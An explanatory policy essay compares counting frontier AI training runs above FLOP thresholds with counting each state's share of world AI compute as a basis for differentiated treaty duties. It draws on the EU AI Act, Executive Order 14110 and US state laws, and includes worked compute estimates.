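# Counting frontier training runs versus counting shares of total AI compute when assigning treaty duties

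## What the two counts measure and why a treaty would need one

A treaty on artificial intelligence could bind all its member states and still ask more of some than of others. Lawyers call these differentiated duties, and to write them negotiators need some measure of each state's weight in AI. Computing power, or "compute", is an obvious candidate because the largest models take enormous amounts of it and because chips and data centres are physical things that inspectors can look for. A training run is the computation that produces a model, and negotiators could count the very large training runs that a state's developers carry out. They could also use the state's share of all the AI computing power in the world.

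No treaty in force assigns duties by either count. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, as a set of principles that each party implements through its own law. The numbers negotiators would use come from domestic laws about companies, and the treaty designs come from researchers.

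### Operations, runs and chips

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. Here, FLOP always counts total work, while FLOP per second measures speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives a conversion based on the Nvidia A100, an AI chip with a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second. Running non-stop at that speed, one A100 would perform about 1.9×10^20 FLOP in a week. Reaching 10^25 FLOP would take about 53,000 such chips a week, or one chip about a thousand years. Reaching 10^26 FLOP would take ten times as many chips or ten times as long.

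During a training run, computers feed a model large amounts of data and adjust its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. Training compute is the total FLOP used in the run. The developer then runs the finished model to answer users' questions or do their work, which is called inference. A model's training compute stays the same however many people use it.

*Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) lists estimates for two older models, 2.2×10^25 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 5×10^25 for Google's Gemini 1.5. By April 2025, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), about 30 publicly available models had passed 10^25 FLOP and two had passed 10^26. These figures are largely outsiders' estimates, since most well-known commercial developers do not publish their FLOP totals. Treaty members would have to get the real totals from the developers or from whoever rents them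 the chips.

Counting chips needs a common unit because a new chip can do the work of several old ones. The research organisation Epoch AI uses the H100-equivalent, which expresses a chip's peak speed in 8-bit operations (low-precision arithmetic that suits AI) as a multiple of an Nvidia H100's. Peak speed overstates the performance of chips that have to wait for data from memory or other chips, but it is listed on the data sheet, so nobody has to run a test. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total above 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, and its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put it at around 20 million by May. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how states could enforce AI agreements, equates a 10-megawatt data centre with roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, so 20 million would fill about 2,000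 sites of that size.

Only some of those chips are training a large model at any given time. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* describes developers dividing their chips between research, training and running models for products, and according to the May estimate, the leading developers do not use most of the world's total. The two counts therefore measure rather different things.

### Why duties would differ between states

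A country with two small data centres has little to inspect, and its companies could not break a ban on giant training runs. Giving every country identical duties would require effort from this one while making the others very little safer, and it may also be harder to persuade it to accept them.

The duties that a treaty might vary include reporting training runs and chips, testing models for safety, allowing inspection of data centres, limiting training, and funding the body that does the checking. Most of these appear in researchers' proposals. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found on-site inspectors in seven and a registry of chip locations in seven. Five would require reports on how operators use their compute, four would require developers to get an authority's approval before training, and two would cap chip production. Some of these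 duties apply to a particular model and others to hardware wherever it is located, while funding for inspections is tied to neither. This is one reason a measure that suits one duty may suit another badly.

The best-developed precedent for unequal duties is in climate law, where the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities holds that all states must act but some owe more. *Untangling the Gordian knot* (Rajamani, 2026) traces the principle's history. Principle 7 of the 1992 Rio Declaration based the greater responsibility of developed countries on both the pressure their societies put on the environment and the technology and money they have. Article 3 of the UN climate convention, from the same year, added the words "respective capabilities" and did not mention contributions to the damage. The convention and the 1997 Kyoto Protocol then listed developed countries in annexes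 and gave them the heavier commitments. The 2015 Paris Agreement has no such list, and its Article 2.2 applies the principle "in the light of different national circumstances". It remained in dispute whether a state's duties should depend on its emissions or its capability until July 2025, when the International Court of Justice named both as grounds in an advisory opinion. But the Court relied mainly on capability when it set the standard of care that customary law requires of each state.

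The annexes show the risk of sorting states in an AI treaty without clear criteria. States put themselves on those lists, which roughly matched the membership of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, at the time. When the Court described a group of states "in between" the developed and the least developed, Judge Xue objected that it had no specific and credible criteria for membership. Rajamani agrees, and adds that the climate treaties have no such criteria for any of their categories. A compute count would at least give negotiators a criterion that outsiders could recalculate. It would not settle the older dispute over whether duties should follow contribution or capability. The threshold count is closer to measuring contribution, because it counts training runs that a state's developers have carried out, while a stock of chips is closer to measuring capability. The parallel with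 climate is loose, because emissions do harm by accumulating, while the FLOP spent on a model are only a rough guide to how dangerous it might be. Writers on AI have begun to borrow the principle anyway. *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (2025) cites the Kyoto Protocol as an example of law that takes a state's level of development into account.

### The two counts defined

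The threshold count is the number of training runs, attributed to state i during a set period, whose training compute is at least T:

N_i(T) = number of runs r of state i with C_r ≥ T

Here C_r is the training compute of run r in FLOP, and T is the threshold, for instance 10^26. The share count is the state's AI computing power divided by the world's:

s_i = K_i / (K_1 + K_2 + … + K_n)

K_j is the AI computing power of state j in H100-equivalents. The sum runs over all n states in the world, including those outside the treaty, because otherwise every member's share would rise whenever a state with many chips stayed out.

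The count of frontier training runs, N, is a whole number that covers a period, usually a year. It is zero for most countries, and other states' actions can't change it. A state's share of total AI compute is measured at a single moment and depends on how much compute every state holds. A state with 400,000 H100-equivalents has 2.7% of a world total of 15 million, but only 2% if the total grows to 20 million and its own stock stays the same. Shares always sum to 100%, so a treaty could use them directly to divide a budget. Run counts have no fixed total, and every state's count can rise in the same year.

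Both formulas need accounting rules in the treaty, and the most contentious rule for runs is whether to count compute used after the main training stage, known as pretraining. After that stage, developers adjust the model with further data (fine-tuning) and with rewards for good answers (reinforcement learning). Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining. They argue that the known statistical laws linking compute to performance are based on pretraining, that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% more compute, and that re-measuring a model after every fine-tune is impractical. The 1% figure dates from 2024 and would need checking again before a treaty relied on it. Legislators have mostly taken a broader approach. Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act, for example, includes fine-tuning and even the generation of synthetic training data.

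Both counts also need an attribution rule to decide which state a run or chip belongs to. A company based in one country may train a model on chips located in a second country and rented from an owner in a third. Attribution by location, owner or user can then assign the same chips to three different states.

### An invented example

Suppose two states each own and use all the chips on their territory, and none elsewhere. In one year, State A's developers complete a single training run of 1.2×10^26 FLOP, and the state holds 0.5% of the world's AI computing power. State B's developers complete ten runs of 9×10^25 FLOP each, and the state holds 12%.

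| Measure | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold count at T = 10^26 | 1 | 0 |
| Threshold count at T = 10^25 | 1 | 10 |
| Share count | 0.5% | 12% |

With a threshold of 10^26, State A has all the duties and State B has none, although B's developers used seven and a half times as much compute on their large runs. With a threshold of 10^25, B has more duties than A if the treaty scales duties with the number of runs, but the two have the same duties if all that matters is whether a state has any qualifying run. B's share of total AI compute is 24 times A's.

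The numbers are invented but physically possible. With 20 million H100-equivalents in the world, A would have 100,000 and B 2.4 million. On the cautious assumption that each chip is no faster than the older A100, A's run would keep its entire stock busy for about 45 days at peak speed. B's ten runs together would take its chips about two weeks, leaving the rest of the year for research, smaller runs and inference, none of which enters the threshold count.

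State B's count of zero also depends on whether compute used after pretraining is included. Suppose the figure of 9×10^25 covers pretraining only. If later training adds 1%, each run stays below 10^26. If it adds 14%, the most that Heim and Koessler knew of for any large model, each run comes to about 1.03×10^26 and B's count at 10^26 goes from zero to ten. Including later training would then cause a cliff effect, a large jump in duties from a small change in the measured quantity.

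### Where the thresholds come from

The lower threshold comes from the European Union's AI Act. Regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP (European Commission, *Article 51*, consolidated text). Its provider must then notify the Commission, assess and reduce risks, and report serious incidents (European Commission, *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*).

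The higher threshold comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences (Federal Register, 2023). These thresholds were a stopgap until the Secretary of Commerce settled on better conditions. Owners of a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second also had to report its location and size. At peak speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days. The order therefore covered both training compute and hardware, but its hardware threshold applied to the size of a single site, not to shares of total compute. The order had been revoked by the end of January 2025, when a new presidential order referred to it as "the revoked Executive Order 14110" (Federal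 Register, 2025).

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), New York's *Section 1420* (2026) and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* have since put the 10^26 threshold into law, in nearly identical wording. All three states also count the compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other later changes. The dates for New York come from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and those for Illinois from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

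| Rule | Threshold | Who carries the duty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10^25 FLOP | Providers of general-purpose models | Duties apply since 2 August 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations | Companies | Revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Developers, with heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Signed 29 September 2025 |
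| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Nongovernmental developers, with the same revenue line | Signed 19 December 2025, amended March 2026, effective 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | More than 10^26 operations | Nongovernmental developers, with the same revenue line | Signed 6 July 2026, effective 1 January 2027 |

All five rules bind companies or other developers. None binds or ranks states, so anyone using their thresholds to do so is using them for a purpose they weren't written for. (The rules all say "more than" where the threshold count says "at least", but no real run will land exactly on the threshold.) Legislators did not regard the numbers as permanent. The Commission must amend the European threshold when technology requires it, and California's Department of Technology must review the state's definition of a frontier model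 every year under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* (Public.law), because a fixed threshold identifies the leading models less well over time.

A treaty would have to change some of the definitions it borrows from existing laws. New York's definition of a "person" covers only nongovernmental bodies, so a model that a defence ministry trained for itself would fall outside the law. A treaty that copied this definition would leave out the runs that rival countries may worry about most. The New York law also applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, so one model can come under the laws of New York, California and the EU at once. That overlap is no problem for regulators, but a treaty that compares countries has to assign each run to one country, or at least divide it by a fixed rule. Otherwise, popular models will inflate the count of every country where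 people use them.

Domestic regulation also relies on the thresholds less than a ranking of countries would. Heim and Koessler defend them as a first filter that should bring a model to the regulator's attention, after which closer evaluation should decide what its developer must do. They warn against letting compute alone settle which safeguards a developer needs, since it is a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk. The American state laws add a revenue test before the heaviest duties apply. A treaty that set each country's duties by its threshold count would include no further test unless the drafters added one.

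## The case for counting only the largest training runs

Supporters of a threshold count focus on the most capable models because they expect the gravest dangers to appear there first. Heim and Koessler, whose 2024 paper sets out the case for compute thresholds, warn that models beyond the current frontier "may have unprecedented and hard-to-predict dangerous capabilities". A government with few evaluators should have them spend their time on those models. To identify the models early, it needs an indicator that is available before training, and Heim and Koessler propose the amount of compute the developer plans to use.

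### From compute to risk

The argument depends on scaling laws. Researchers have found that when developers put more compute into pretraining, the model's loss (its average prediction error) falls at a fairly predictable rate. Lower loss usually brings better performance on real tasks. A more capable model can do more damage, both because it is more useful to someone with bad intentions and because more people will depend on it when it fails.

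Training compute is only loosely linked to danger. Abilities sometimes appear suddenly while loss is falling smoothly, and the danger of a given ability depends on how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler therefore call compute a crude proxy, but they prefer it because better measures come too late. Evaluators can't test a model for dangerous abilities until it exists, and nobody knows how many users it will have until after release. But a developer knows roughly how much compute it will need before the run starts, because it has to arrange for thousands of chips in advance. A regulator who hears about the run at that point can require strong security during training.

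Compute is also hard to fake. A developer might be able to lower a model's benchmark score without making the model much less useful, but cutting compute while keeping the same methods produces a weaker model. A cloud company that rents out the chips can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the training data or the model's design. A high compute threshold also spares small developers. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting chips for a training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and $70 million at 10^26, more than most universities and start-ups can afford.

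They compare their first filter with the EU's Digital Services Act, which uses a threshold of 45 million monthly users to decide which online platforms must assess their risks. They propose that crossing the threshold should trigger notification, testing and a few precautions, such as strong security, and that a developer should be free to drop the precautions if the tests show that the model is harmless. They add that, other things being equal, stricter requirements should have higher thresholds.

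A 2024 analysis considered three ranges for a training compute threshold. A threshold between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP would cover only models beyond the existing frontier. One between 10^25 and 10^26 would include the leading models of the day, and one between 10^24 and 10^25 would add a margin of safety but burden many developers whose models later proved harmless. Executive Order 14110 took the first approach and the EU AI Act the second. A treaty meant to leave most states alone would naturally use the highest threshold.

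Some of this is already out of date, above all the idea that few models exceed 10^25 FLOP. In July 2024 Heim and Koessler knew of one model with an officially reported total above that threshold and a handful of likely others. Outside estimates put the number at about 30 by April 2025, and in April 2026 Bertuzzi (2026), a reporter at the regulatory news service MLex, wrote that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months. Heim and Koessler's cost figures also look low. They counted only chip rental for the final run, at an hourly price they called optimistic, while the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) puts the cost of a 10^25 FLOP run at tens of millions of euros. Critics such as Sara Hooker dispute Heim and Koessler's more basic claim, that compute tracks capability and risk.

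### How the European Commission adds up a run

The reliability of a run count depends on how each run's compute is calculated. The most detailed public instructions for this calculation are in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). They do not bind developers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

The developer generally counts all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including later training stages and the generation of synthetic data, unless that data is publicly accessible. If the developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it counts the compute used to generate all 100. A developer that builds on an existing model's parameters must also count the compute that went into them.

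The developer may leave safety tests, failed experiments, and research that only taught its staff something out of its compute total. It may also leave out the compute used to train a parent model in distillation, where one model learns from another's outputs. This last exclusion could matter a good deal to a treaty, because a country's developers could acquire some of the abilities of a much larger foreign model by distilling it, while their total included only the compute they used themselves.

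From the start of the large pretraining run onward, everything the same developer does to a model counts as part of that model. An updated version is therefore not a new entry in the count, but the compute used for the update is added to the model's total, so a model can cross the threshold months after pretraining has finished.

The Commission offers two ways of estimating the total. The hardware-based formula is

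C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip in FLOP per second, and U the average fraction of that speed the run achieves. In one of the Commission's own examples, an image model took 200,000 chip-hours on A100s. With a peak of 300 trillion FLOP per second and half of it in use, that comes to about 10^23 FLOP.

The architecture-based method counts the operations in the model's own mathematics. The developer multiplies the number of passes the training data makes through the model by the operations in each pass. For some large language models in which every parameter works on every token (a word or piece of a word), this shortens to

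C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is made up of about two operations per parameter to process a token and four to work out how the parameters should change. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens comes to about 7.5×10^22 FLOP.

Developers may use any method they judge accurate to within 30% of the figure they report, and they must write down their assumptions. They must make the first estimate before pretraining begins. If it is above 10^25 FLOP, they must notify the Commission within two weeks.

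### A worked estimate

A hypothetical language model has 400 billion parameters. Its developer pretrains it on 30 trillion tokens, uses it to generate 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text, and trains it on the best 1 trillion. Finally, the developer runs reinforcement learning on 8,000 H100 chips for 30 days. The Commission uses a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second for this chip, and the example assumes the chips run at half that rate.

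| Stage | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6 × 4×10^11 × 3×10^13 | 7.2×10^25 |
| Writing the synthetic text | 2 × 4×10^11 × 10^13 | 0.8×10^25 |
| Training on the part it keeps | 6 × 4×10^11 × 10^12 | 0.24×10^25 |
| Reinforcement learning | 8,000 × 2.6×10^6 s × 9.89×10^14 × 0.5 | 1.0×10^25 |
| Total | | 9.3×10^25 |

The factor in the second row is 2 because writing text does not change the parameters. As a check on the first row, the hardware formula also gives about 7.2×10^25 FLOP for 20,000 H100s running for 84 days at half their peak speed.

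The model is far above the European threshold and just below 10^26. But with the 30% margin, the true figure could be anywhere from about 6.5×10^25 to 1.2×10^26. If a treaty set its threshold at 10^26 and allowed the same margin, nobody could be sure whether to count this run. Counting pretraining alone, as Heim and Koessler advise, would settle this case, since even 30% more than 7.2×10^25 is below 10^26. But it would leave out more than a fifth of the compute that went into the model.

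Suppose a second company modifies the model. The European Commission treats the modifier as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute, which here means about 3.1×10^25 FLOP. If the modifier does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the threshold for modifying a model above 10^25 FLOP is a third of that amount, or about 3.3×10^24 FLOP. The Commission presumes that the modified model has high-impact capabilities because the original had them. So if the second company is in another country and the treaty copies this rule, the modification adds a full entry to that country's count, even if it used little more than a third of the original's compute.

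As far as the public record shows, these counting rules remained in place through 2026. The EU amended the AI Act in May through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026. The changes postponed many duties for high-risk systems but left those for general-purpose models on schedule, the National Law Review reported. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 10^25 threshold faces more pressure to change. Reviewing it was among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But Bertuzzi wrote in April that the Commission had not committed to a change, although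 experts and EU governments had asked for one.

### What treaty writers have done with the idea

Proposals for international agreements mostly use lower thresholds than domestic laws do. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals published since 2023 and found that most would regulate models above a set amount of training compute. The table below compares four of the proposed thresholds with 10^26, which Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, takes as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny. The last column shows how long a single A100 would need to reach each amount at peak speed.

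| Threshold | Proposal | One A100 would need |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil | 37 days |
| 10^23 | Tolga Bilge | 10 years |
| 10^24 | Robert Trager and colleagues | 100 years |
| 10^25 | The campaign group PauseAI | 1,000 years |
| 10^26 | Belfield | 10,000 years |

Miotti and Wasil's treaty would ban developing models above a global compute cap, which member states would review at least once a year. The cap would start very low, at 10^21 FLOP. According to Belfield's figures, GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, took about twice that much. Counting runs at that level would cover universities and small companies in many countries, and would not show which states matter most.

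The low figures serve a different purpose. Miotti and Wasil want a ban with a wide safety margin, and they expect better algorithms to make small runs more dangerous. Under Heim and Koessler's rule of proportion, a ban should instead have a high threshold, because it is about the strictest requirement there is. Either position can be defended for regulating models, but only a high threshold singles out a few states.

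The cap applies to runs, and every member state has the same duty to enforce it. Some proposals add further tiers. Scholefield and colleagues describe a separate plan by Miotti and Wasil in which only a multinational consortium could develop models above 10^24 FLOP. Bilge would reserve runs above 10^23 for a joint international laboratory and prohibit everything above 2.5×10^25. Under such rules, a state's duties do not grow with the number of its runs, because its own developers may not carry out any above the threshold.

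Belfield proposes that national law first require companies to notify their government before a frontier training run. As the technology advanced, they might also have to submit a risk assessment or obtain approval. Inspectors would audit large data centres, and regulators could eventually decide whether a company may release a model. Belfield expects this to affect five to ten very large companies, each training such a model once or twice a year. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would check each country's rules. A further agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would stop states without certified rules from importing advanced chips.

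Under this plan, the compute threshold decides which runs a company must report, while any state that wants to import the chips must have a certified system of regulation, even if nobody there has ever trained a frontier model. Belfield acknowledges that the case for the plan would be much weaker if scaling laws failed, or if algorithms or methods for training across many sites improved greatly.

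Scholefield and colleagues' own treaty sits between these designs. Above a compute threshold, developers would have to undergo audits of their models, their information security and their management. A network of national AI safety institutes could order a pause if it found the risks unacceptable. The threshold again selects runs, and states accept that a body outside their control may halt one of them. (The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement combines a limit on runs with controls on chips.)

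None of these proposals ranks states by their number of runs, and many duties do not require it. If the duty is to report, test or pause a particular run, a state whose developers never cross the threshold has almost nothing to do. States with frontier developers have more duties without being named, and a state's position changes as soon as its developers start a qualifying run. This is probably the best feature of counting runs. Climate negotiators had to write lists of countries, which would be unnecessary here. The treaty would need a number for each state only for duties that do not attach to any single run, such as paying for the inspectorate.

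### Which state a run belongs to, and when

Suppose a company headquartered in State C trains a model with 1.2×10^26 FLOP on chips rented in State D. Belfield's domestic rules would cover models "trained within its territory, or by companies headquartered in its territory", so both C and D would have authority over this one. The overlap is useful for safety because either government could step in, but a ranking has to assign the run to one state.

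For a threshold count, attributing each training run to the developer's home state seems the best default. That state can order the company to test the model or hold it back, whereas State D may know only that a foreign customer has rented a lot of chips. Companies could also move rented computing to a country with few duties much faster than they could move their headquarters. State D would still need to allow inspections, because the data centers are there.

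Assigning a run to the developer's home state also leaves gaps, because developers can work through foreign subsidiaries or joint ventures. The European Commission's definition of a provider partly addresses this. A company that commissions a model from another company and puts it on the market is the provider, and for a consortium the provider is usually the coordinator. A treaty could assign the run to the provider's state.

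Negotiators should have the treaty body compare the whole run with the threshold before deciding which state it belongs to. Otherwise, if the company in State C split its run equally between data centres in two countries, each would host 6×10^25 FLOP, and neither part would reach 10^26.

The treaty also needs a time window. If a state's only frontier developer completes a large run every 18 months, annual counts could go 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, and the state would lose its duties every third year even though its pace of training had not changed. A rolling three-year window would give a steady count of two. Drafters must also choose when a run enters the count. The start of training is the safest choice if the aim is early warning, but under the Commission's method a model can pass the threshold through later training, so drafters need a second check.

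A treaty that copied the EU AI Act's rules on which models are covered could miss a very large model that a company or government kept for its own research. The Act's duties apply to providers that put a model on the Union's market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. The Commission treats some internal use as a release, for instance where that use is essential to a service for other people.

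If the count exists to track the gravest risks, it should include unreleased models, which thieves can steal and owners can misuse. Leaving them out would be strange, since the measure's supporters value it because it works before release. Including them makes the count harder to check, however. A cloud company can confirm a customer's compute use, as Heim and Koessler point out, but a developer with its own data centres has no outside company to do this. Belfield suggests regular usage reports to auditors, who could also send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared run. The challenges would work only for chips that the auditors knew about.

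### Runs just over the line and runs far above it

At a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, a run of 1.1×10^26 FLOP adds one to a state's count, and so does a run of 5.5×10^27, which is fifty times larger. If one state has only the smaller run and another has only the larger, their counts are equal, which seems absurd if the purpose is to measure weight.

Heim and Koessler could reply that both models deserve a closer look, and that the larger one will face stricter safeguards if tests show it to be more dangerous. Similarly, when a developer argues that its model is not among the most advanced, the European Commission considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold, along with benchmark results and other evidence.

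The difference in danger is also likely to be much smaller than the difference in compute. Scaling laws are roughly power laws, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts the reducible part of the loss by a similar proportion. A run fifty times larger is therefore unlikely to produce a model fifty times as capable. A treaty could reflect this by giving one point for passing 10^26 and another for passing 10^27. The larger run would then score two points and the smaller run would score one.

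This is a good reply for rules about models. It works less well for dividing up the cost of inspections, because no later evaluation corrects the count. Negotiators could instead add up the compute of all qualifying runs, which would give the larger run fifty times the weight. But they would then be measuring how much computing a state's developers do, and would have to explain why they left out all the computing below the threshold.

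## The case for counting a state's share of all AI compute

Few authors have proposed assigning treaty duties by each state's share of the world's AI compute, so the case for it has to draw on research on compute governance and on treaties about other subjects. The first argument is that counting only training runs above a threshold leaves out other important uses of compute. Developers also use chips to test ideas, train models they never release, and run finished models for millions of people. A state whose companies do a great deal of this has power over AI, and can do harm with it, even if none of their runs reaches 10^26 FLOP.

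### Where the compute goes

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. With Google's and Meta's frontier laboratories included, the total was probably somewhat less than half. Epoch AI calls these figures more tentative than its usual data. Much of the remaining compute probably went to smaller language-model developers, to people running open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), and to systems for images, biology, robotics and recommendations.

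Even the leading developers spend only part of their compute on training. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between inference and research and development (R&D), which includes training. Anthropic favoured R&D more heavily. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that it spent about $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reported that the company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, with less than a third going to serving customers.

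Anthropic has also begun to publish a breakdown of its R&D compute, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026). For one week in July, safety work took about 6% of that compute and AI-driven research about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). A single week at one company is thin evidence, but no treaty body could have worked out these figures from the size of Anthropic's training runs.

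Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much R&D money goes into the runs that produce released models. They used the stock market documents of the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, and an earlier estimate for OpenAI.

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Part spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
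| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. MiniMax's higher figure depends heavily on one video model. Denain and Wu could only place that model's training cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without that model's family, the figure falls to about 12%.

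To price a run, Denain and Wu convert its FLOP into chip-hours and then into dollars:

cost = C / (H × U × 3,600) × p

The European Commission's hardware-based formula relates a run's training compute to its chip-hours, the chips' peak speed and the fraction of that speed achieved. With a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second, 30% utilisation and a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 94 million chip-hours and costs about $190 million. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). A run that just reached the highest threshold now in law would have cost a little over 1% of that.

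These proportions allow a rough guess at how much of the world's AI compute goes into the leading developers' final runs. If the five largest developers used half of the total, put half of that into R&D, and put a tenth of their R&D into final runs, those runs would take 2.5% of the world's AI compute, or about 6% with MiniMax's proportion. The guess mixes different years and treats dollars as operations, although final runs get more FLOP for the same money because experiments leave chips idle more often. But even if the true figure were 5%, a count of these runs would ignore about 95% of the world's AI compute.

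### What the other computing is good for

Counting only frontier training runs leaves out most AI computing, including experiments. These clearly have some bearing on power or risk, because they are how developers find out which methods work. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who learns what worked at the frontier could reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost. A threshold count would record one run for each developer, while a share count gives more weight to the state whose developers ran the experiments.

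Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes the role of experiments with a simple model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ L^0.55 × R^0.45

In Tadepalli's equation, the speed of AI progress depends on R&D compute and on research labour, whether people or AI systems supply it. Quadrupling compute alone makes progress about 1.9 times as fast, quadrupling labour alone makes it about 2.1 times as fast, and quadrupling both makes it four times as fast. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had attributed 80% of a recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI itself. Tadepalli replies that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more compute for them, and that AI's part falls below half once the extra compute is counted. He concludes that the evidence favours rules restricting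 R&D compute. The equation's exponents are assumptions, though he argues that the result does not depend on its exact form.

The other large use of compute is running finished models, and the number of chips limits how much work they can do. If one chip produces 1,000 tokens a second and an AI agent needs 50, each chip can run 20 agents. A state with 5,000 chips could then run 100,000 agents, and a state with 500,000 chips could run 10 million. If both states downloaded the same open-weight model and trained nothing themselves, both would have a threshold count of zero, but the second could use a hundred times as many agents to search for flaws in other countries' software, for example.

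The philosopher Toby Ord extended this point in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). Developers had begun to improve results by giving models more compute to reason with, instead of only making the pretraining run larger. Ord considered two possibilities. If most of the extra inference happens when customers use the model, its abilities depend on how much compute the user can pay for, and rules based on training compute become much less effective. If the inference happens inside the developer's training programme, the effects are harder to predict, and might include a form of self-improvement in which each model helps to train the next. The second possibility is a weaker argument for a share count than the first, because counting rules like the European Commission's already include synthetic data and reinforcement learning. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute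 Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) examines inference scaling in relation to a proposed agreement that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP.

Training compute may also be less closely tied to the frontier than a threshold count requires. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a comment on the forum LessWrong, noted that these totals include training after pretraining and called the news bad for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Another user replied that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more. The disclosure is also a problem for a share count, since it suggests that a state with few chips can train a strong model. But such a state would still have fewer chips for experiments and could run fewer copies of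 the model.

### Dividing runs and hiding chips

A developer can stay below a threshold by training several models of 9×10^25 FLOP instead of one larger one, as developers in the hypothetical State B did. This doesn't change the state's share of compute, because the state has the same chips either way. The share also doesn't depend on disputed questions about how to count a run's compute, such as whether to include distillation or when one model becomes another.

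A state's share of compute also reflects what it could do soon. At half of peak speed, about 78,000 H100s would complete 10^26 FLOP in 30 days. That is 0.4% of a world total of 20 million, so a state with that share and no runs above the threshold could complete one in a month. This assumes that the chips have fast enough connections to work on one model, which scattered chips often lack.

Chips are also easier to track than most things that AI developers use. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why compute suits regulation. Inspectors can detect it, since large-scale AI needs thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Suppliers can deny it to a buyer, which is much harder with data or algorithms. It can be measured, and a handful of companies dominate key parts of the chip supply chain,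 including design, fabrication and the lithography machines that print the smallest circuits. The paper suggests estimating each actor's AI capabilities from public information about its compute, and discusses an international registry of AI chips. Two years later, Anthropic expressed a similar view of verification, calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

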